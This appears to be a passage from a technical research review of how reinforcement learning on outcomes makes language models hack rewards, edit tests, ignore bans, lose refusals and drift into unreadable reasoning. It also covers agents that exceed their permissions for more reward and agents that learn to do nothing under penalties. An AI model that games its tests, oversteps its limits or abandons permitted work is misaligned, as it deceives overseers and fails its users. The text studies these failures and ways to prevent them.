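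Another explanation doesn't involve shared weights. An agent that rewrites test.py always passes, while one that writes a careless program passes only if the tests miss its mistake. Carelessness therefore probably succeeds less often than care, even under weak tests, in which case the covariance law predicts that it would not spread. The experiments also used different models, and Khalifa and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on examples that included hacks.

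EleutherAI had difficulty training models to hack, which is consistent with the hypothesis because each of its 26 exploits worked on only some problems. In one typical run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. But some of the exploits were also hard to find, so comparing them with the universal LeetCode loophole can't isolate the effect of u.

A better test would vary only the share of prompts on which the exploit works, keeping the model, the data and the exploit the same. In Countdown-Code, for example, the grader could restore the original test.py on a random share of prompts. If the hypothesis is right, hacking should increase sharply only when the model's edits to the file survive on enough prompts. For the coding agent, the break-even point under the simple formula is 20% of prompts at the start of training.

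Such a test would also show whether restoring the file on some prompts protects the others. The agent would have to be unable to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because otherwise it might learn to tamper only where the file stays editable, and training on the remaining prompts would do little to discourage that.

### Hacking under an instruction that forbids it

Whether a model separates two contexts also affects how well it follows rules that appear only in some prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the run_tests() loophole. Every training prompt began with the same *prefix*, an opening instruction that told the model it was an expert Python programmer and should write correct code. The prefix did not mention reward hacking. The researchers then tested the model with other prefixes, including one that told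 it to solve problems normally and added "Do not resort to reward hacking".

Before training, the model never hacked under any of these prefixes. After training, it hacked in 49.8% of responses under the programmer prefix and 53.6% under the prefix that forbade hacking. These figures are averages of three runs, and the difference between them is well within the variation between runs. They count only responses in which the model wrote a self-passing run_tests() and got the problem wrong.

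The ban never appeared in training, so a developer who checked the training record for violations would have found none. Yet the finished model ignored the ban in about half of its responses. Training had reinforced the forbidden act on prompts that did not ban it by name, and the model kept doing it on prompts that did.

This doesn't show that training destroyed a habit of obeying the ban. The original model didn't hack without the ban either, so it may not have been obeying the ban when it avoided hacking. The trained model might also fail to recognise that writing run_tests() counts as reward hacking. An explicit instruction had more effect in another of the study's experiments. After fine-tuning on examples of accepting harmful requests, Qwen3-4B accepted all harmful requests when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse them cut this to 26.2%, although the original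 model had accepted none under the same prompt.

Zhao and colleagues explain the spread through a *default persona*, the way a model behaves without special instructions. They propose that this default also influences behaviour under more specific instructions, so training in a context close to the default should affect many contexts, while training in an unusual one should have more local effects. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 prefixes and two base models, and measured how close the model's internal state under each prefix was to its default state. The closer the training prefix was to the default, the more the behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

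This similarity may be a rough proxy for gradient overlap in the sum over prompts, though the study did not measure overlap directly. The study also trained these 120 models with supervised fine-tuning, so the correlation might differ under reinforcement learning.

Earlier training can also change this pattern. When a model first learned to hack without a system prompt and was then trained again under a different prefix, the gap in hacking between that prefix and others shrank from 51.0 to 5.8 percentage points. A rule that seems safely separate from the training context may become less separate after several stages of training.

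### A KL penalty on prompts outside the task

To limit the spread, Zhao and colleagues propose *persona-preserving regularisation*. The model learns from rewards under the programmer prefix as usual, but it also generates responses to prompts without any system message, and a KL penalty discourages those responses from departing from the original model's behaviour. An ordinary KL penalty would apply to the rewarded rollouts instead.

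They compared this with an ordinary penalty and with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt describes the hack and permits it, in the hope that the model will hack only when it has permission. The accuracy column averages the results under four test prefixes:

| Training method | Hacking under the programmer prefix | Hacking under the ban | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
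| GRPO | 49.8% | 53.6% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 0.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% |

The new penalty nearly eliminated hacking while keeping the gain in accuracy, even under the programmer prefix, where the penalty did not apply. The protection must therefore have spread to those prompts through the shared weights, as hacking does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made hacks rarer in all contexts, so the model had fewer chances to sample one and be rewarded for it.

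The accuracy advantage over an ordinary penalty is less certain. It is about four points on 150 test problems, and with three runs per method, scores under a single prefix varied by up to six points. Both penalties also used the same coefficient, 0.05, and a smaller one might have preserved more of the accuracy gain under the ordinary penalty.

It is also unclear how long the protection would last. Raising hacking from this model's starting rate of about 0.09% to certainty would add about 7 nats of KL divergence. At a coefficient of 0.05, that is a penalty of 0.35, while a successful hack earned a reward of 3. Even the ordinary KL penalty therefore leaves hacking worthwhile on problems the model can't solve, so it probably worked by keeping the model from learning to hack within the 200 training steps. The persona-preserving penalty is weaker still, because a model that hacked only under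 the programmer prefix would incur no penalty.

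## Constraints that neither help nor hinder success

Hacks spread because they earn reward where honest work often fails. Following a neutral instruction, such as one to write code comments in British spelling, doesn't affect the outcome, so under the covariance law the expected change in how often the model follows it is zero. The model should therefore keep following it at the same rate through any amount of training, apart from random variation and side effects from other prompts.

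Suppose one of 16 rollouts uses American spelling and three of the 16 pass. The American rollout is one of the three with probability 3/16, in which case GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.08. Otherwise it gets −0.48. Its expected advantage is zero, but each update still makes American spelling more or less likely.

These pushes matter most when successes are rare. If 208 of 1,000 rollouts pass and 1% use American spelling, about two of the passing rollouts will use it, and rarely more than five. If only ten rollouts pass, there is about a 10% chance that at least one uses it, in which case at least a tenth of the reinforced rollouts have American spelling. On very hard tasks, a neutral habit can therefore change a lot by chance, much as a habit of writing code grew under random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*.

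When all of a model's attempts fail, outcome-based training should not change its habits. Li and Shi trained an eight-billion-parameter model in two runs to fix software bugs that were far too hard for it. Practically every attempt failed, so there were almost no differences in reward for the model to learn from. In both runs, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode at the start and at the end. This is a weak test of whether habits survive training, because the model learned nothing. A better test would use training that teaches the model a lot while leaving the habit out of the reward.

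### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues, with a theorem and tests on five sets of harmful prompts, that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaves a model's refusals of harmful requests intact.

The theorem assumes that each response follows one of a fixed number of paths. A path r determines the chance of success, g(r), and the chance that the response is safe, s(r). Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each path by w(r) = e^(g(r)/β) and rescales, as in the earlier derivation. The average level of safety then changes by

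Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the reference policy supplies both the covariance and the mean. (Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an equality.) It is the counterpart of the covariance law for the end of training instead of a single step.

They then assume that safety and success are statistically independent across paths, so the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. The result comes almost entirely from this assumption, which is slightly stronger than saying that the habit is neutral. The assumption is false for the coding agent's ban on editing test.py, where the same formula gives a fall in compliance from 99% to 95.2% as β approaches zero, the same as the filter baseline.

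For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound. The change in safety can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. This divergence takes the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the reference policy. For the coding agent as β approaches zero, the ratio is 1/0.208, or 4.81, for successes and 0 for failures:

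0.208 × 3.81² + 0.792 × 1² ≈ 3.81

The square root is 1.95, but compliance is a probability and can't change by more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out the agent losing the habit completely. At β = 1 the bound is 0.51, while the actual change is 0.01. The bound falls below 1 only when β is above about 0.56. Cho and colleagues used coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 in their own training.

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on 1,418 prompts about hate speech, physical danger and other harmful subjects. One automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and another judged whether the response was harmful. Averaged over the models trained with verifiable rewards, the score fell by 0.02 and the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the score rose by 0.83 and the share rose by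 about 25 percentage points.

The averages hide changes in both directions. On the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts, the shares of harmful responses were:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
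| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The model that refused harmful prompts most reliably before training became noticeably worse at it. Its failure rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of almost four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the largest improvements, but it had answered most of the harmful prompts before training, so it had little tendency to refuse that training could weaken.

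The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because the models improved by such different amounts. The two supervised models raised their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the same starting model's score only to 16.7%, so that model may have forgotten less because it learned less. Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence of persistence. Its score rose from 0.3% to 15.6% on AIME and from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH-500, while its share of harmful responses rose by only two percentage points.

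Refusing harmful requests is almost entirely neutral in this setting because mathematics problems never call for it, so training never compared safe with unsafe responses. The theorem treats each prompt separately, whereas the experiments measure how training on some prompts affects responses to others through shared weights. The measured side effects were mostly small and had no consistent direction.

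### Instructions about length and format

Instructions attached to the mathematics problem itself are closer to the rule about test.py. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark of 420 problems, each with one to three added instructions, such as to avoid commas, answer only in Chinese or finish with a set phrase. A program checks whether the response follows them. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on 50.7% of the problems.

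That figure alone can't show erosion, since the models may never have followed the instructions reliably. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained four models themselves, on a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO, supervised fine-tuning on 18,000 solutions from a stronger model, or fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The table gives the share of MathIF problems on which each model followed all the instructions:

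| Starting model | Before | GRPO only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

Before any of this training, the models already broke at least one instruction on 84% to 91% of problems. GRPO alone lowered compliance in all four models, but in three of them by only two, four and eight problems out of 420. Only the fall in Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 compliant problems to 44, is hard to explain by chance. When GRPO followed fine-tuning, it changed the count by at most three problems. This is roughly what the law predicts for a neutral habit, although compliance was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall further.

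The instructions were probably not neutral, however. In 21 of the 23 models, adding them reduced the share of correct answers. Fu and colleagues also tried repeating the instructions at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer. With Qwen3-32B, compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, correct answers fell much further, from 51.9% to 30.0%. Part of the loss may come from interrupting the model, since the method also extends its reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. But if following an instruction takes effort away from solving the problem, the instruction conflicts with success, and outcome-based training should reduce compliance with it.

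Response length can affect whether constraints survive, but less directly. In further runs, Fu and colleagues continued training a small reasoning model with response limits ranging from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Responses that exceeded the limit received no reward.

| Longest response allowed | Followed all instructions | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
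| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

Longer reasoning mostly helped with the mathematics, so the reward favoured it, but compliance tended to be lower when the model could reason at length. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of an instruction when thousands of tokens separate it from the answer. If so, training can erode a rule that does not itself reduce reward, by rewarding other behaviour that makes the rule harder to follow. Compliance at the longest and shortest limits differs by only 20 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

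Later studies have found that compliance is lower still inside the reasoning, which a grader of final answers ignores. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions with instructions about language, length or format. The models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time on average when it applied to the final response, and 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning. None ever reasoned in JSON, a structured data format, or entirely in capital letters when told to, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

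Kwon and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show that outcome rewards caused this gap. The models may never have learned to apply instructions to their reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on suitable examples raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B from 11% to 27%, which suggests that lack of practice is part of the explanation. Following some of the instructions also had a drawback. The word limit was short enough that a model ignoring it would meet it only a fifth of the time, so obeying it usually meant reasoning less.

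Developers can also put such instructions into the reward. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which this directly improved instruction-following. But a model can then satisfy the checker without giving a useful answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that publicly released models followed more instructions after such training but wrote worse responses. Adding a bonus based on the response's likelihood largely removed this loss of quality in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

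### Readable reasoning

Developers generally want to be able to read a model's reasoning, partly so that they can monitor it. A grader that checks only the final answer does not reward clarity, so the reasoning can become hard to follow. In the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese (Sullivan and Koller, 2026, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*). When DeepSeek added a penalty to discourage this, readability improved but performance fell.

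The loss suggests that keeping to one language was not neutral, and that being free to switch helped the model reach correct answers. But a second reward term can also slow learning by competing with the first, even if the behaviour it targets has no effect on success. We would also need to know how often the base model switched languages before training to call the mixing erosion. Sullivan and Koller add that bilingual people switch languages too, so mixing may not be a departure from human language.

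They study the wider problem of *language drift*, in which a model's wording moves away from ordinary human usage. They measure it as the KL divergence from human writing to the model's output, KL(human ‖ model), over the reasoning and answer together. Their first theorem is that training on outcomes alone puts no limit on drift. The proof mixes the starting policy with one that always gives the best answer after the least human-like reasoning possible. As the second policy gets more weight, the expected reward never falls and the divergence grows without limit. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because a model that fits a fixed dataset at least as well as it did at the start can't move arbitrarily far from human writing.

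The theorem shows that the objective permits the policies in its proof, but a policy gradient doesn't specifically push the model towards them. Under the filter baseline, readable and unreadable reasoning that lead to the same correct answer keep their original proportions. Sullivan and Koller accept that the theorem doesn't make drift inevitable, and that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

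Another of their theorems states that for any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up performance. However, the proof depends on the answers and not on the language, so drift can grow without limit even if every sentence the model writes is plain English. Suppose people solve a certain problem 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the words people use but produces the successful versions more often. If it is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.37 nats. At 99.9999% the drift is 1.06 nats, and at 100% it is infinite, because the model never makes a mistake that people sometimes make.

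Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people mostly get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words with a different meaning. This is true of a model that keeps the faulty reasoning, but a model could instead learn to produce more often the sound reasoning that a few people already manage. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether readability reduces reward.

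Their experiments test the narrower hypothesis that drift appears when a model has to learn something new. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, running each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at successive points and had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question.

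With Llama and Gemma, the readers guessed less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. With Qwen, there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen already gave a correct answer on about 61% of problems but often went on to invent further questions, so much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Llama and Gemma gave correct answers on 8% and 3% of problems before training, so they had to learn to solve them.

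This supports the hypothesis, with two reservations. First, the study compares two kinds of training, not a model before and after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on clearly written solutions may have made reasoning easier to follow, in which case that improvement, rather than drift under reinforcement learning, accounts for some of the gap. Second, the study included only three small models, so some other difference between Qwen and the other two could explain the result.

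Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than their fine-tuned counterparts were, as if each run had drifted in its own direction. This fits the idea that readable wording neither helps nor hinders success but is subject to chance. If odd wording earned more reward, we might expect the runs to develop similar oddities. Chance would make them diverge, and it has a large effect when successes are rare. For example, if 1% of Gemma's rollouts passed at the start, then in groups of 64, one of the two sizes Sullivan and Koller tried, about 72% of the groups with any success would have exactly one. That rollout would get an advantage of +7.9, and training would reinforce its wording along with its answer.

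### Rules that agents broke from the start

Li and Shi report what looks like the most serious erosion of neutral rules. They trained agents on simulated system administration and customer service, with rules such as checking a precondition before acting, reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on the outcome learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

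For their main result, Li and Shi report that the share of episodes without a violation starts near zero and rises to almost 100% when training includes a penalty. The untrained model was therefore already breaking the rules almost every time, so outcome-only training failed to correct existing violations rather than eroding compliance. The covariance law predicts this when v is close to 1, because there are hardly any compliant rollouts to compare with the rest.

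Some of the rules were probably not neutral either. Checking a precondition or reading a file takes an extra step, which gives the agent one more chance to make a mistake or run out of time. Not repeating a request saves a step but gives up the chance that the second request works.

On TerminalBench, Li and Shi report 3.71 harmful actions per episode at the end of training without a penalty and 0.66 with one. They give no rate for the untrained model, so the comparison shows the effect of the penalty but not whether the outcome reward itself raised or lowered the number of harmful actions, or had no effect on it.

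Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, did measure violations before training, but for rules that conflict with success. In these tasks, an agent built on Qwen3.5-4B can finish the job within its permissions, but some way of exceeding them always earns more reward than any permitted strategy. For example, calling an outside service more often than allowed lets the agent complete more work. Training on the task reward made existing violations more frequent and produced violations on tasks where Shen had seen none before. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, the agent ended up committing violations that increased its reward in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task.

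Some of the violations that seemed new may not have been. One group consisted of nine tasks with no violations in 36 attempts, four per task. An agent that breaks a rule 20% of the time has a 41% chance of getting through four attempts without breaking it. But a rise to nearly 100% is far too large for such errors in the starting rate to explain, and there is no comparable evidence of a rise for Li and Shi's neutral rules.

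### How a penalty on the path creates a gradient

If the outcome reward is indifferent to a rule, a developer who wants compliance has to add something that isn't. Li and Shi explain when an added signal has an effect by looking at how much rewards vary within a group. Let O be the outcome reward and Φ a score for the path, for instance −1 if the rollout breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. If c is the weight of the path score, the total reward is R = O + c·Φ, and its variance within the group is

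Var(R) = Var(O) + c²·Var(Φ) + 2c·Cov(O, Φ)

When every rollout passes or every rollout fails, the first and last terms are zero, but the middle term is nonzero if some rollouts break the rule and others keep it. If one of 16 failed rollouts breaks the rule, GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. The size of c doesn't change these values, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For a neutral rule, the last term also averages zero in mixed groups, so the penalty favours compliance and the outcome reward doesn't oppose this on average.

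When the rule conflicts with success, the last term matters. Suppose the coding agent's only pass in a group of 16 comes from editing test.py, and the penalty is c = 0.5. The three terms are 0.059, 0.015 and −0.059, so the total variance is 0.015. The violating rollout earns 0.5 and the others earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the violating rollout an advantage of +3.87, the same as with no penalty. At c = 1, the penalty cancels the reward and the group produces no update. The advantage becomes negative only when c is above 1.

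Shen derives the same threshold for the best policy overall, which complies only if the penalty exceeds the gap between the highest reward possible with a violation and the highest possible without one. The penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 that Khalifa and colleagues tried in Countdown-Code were below this threshold on any problem the model couldn't solve honestly.

Li and Shi avoid part of this difficulty by normalising the outcome and path scores separately before combining them. They also apply the penalty only to the tokens of the offending action, so it doesn't discourage the rest of the rollout. On TerminalBench, the penalised agents took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about four for agents trained on the outcome alone. Harmful actions per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05.

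According to the variance formula, a penalty has as little effect as the outcome if all 16 rollouts break the rule in the same way, because Var(Φ) is then zero. Li and Shi therefore start training with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and reward compliant actions as well as penalising violations. Without these additions, their agents did not reliably learn to be both successful and compliant.

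### The inaction trap

A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose all 16 rollouts fail and four of them break a rule. Only the penalty distinguishes them, so each of the 12 clean rollouts gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other four gets −1.73. A rollout that gives up at once is clean and receives the same +0.58 as one that works carefully for an hour. Because working risks a violation and giving up does not, training gradually favours giving up. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

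One demonstration used a model of 30 billion parameters that wrote mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. When training penalised steps that produced an error and gave no reward for finishing, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding credit for progress on the proof prevented this collapse in only one run out of three. Rewarding the outcome encourages continued attempts, but only if some attempts succeed.

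In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting also caused a collapse within a few updates, because the agent could obey them most easily by never taking the risky actions. Rules taken from the airline's own policy didn't cause a collapse, but they still hindered training. In one comparison, the average training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules added.

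These results all rely on rules that a program can check. For rules that require judgement, Li and Shi tried using the model itself as the judge, in a customer service setting where nearly every attempt failed. The judge flagged every violation that the program caught, and about 6% of its flags were false positives. Agents trained with it still committed 0.94 violations per episode and never completed a task. Agents trained with the program's penalty averaged 0.38 violations and a 33% success rate, but results varied so much across the three runs that probably only one of them succeeded.
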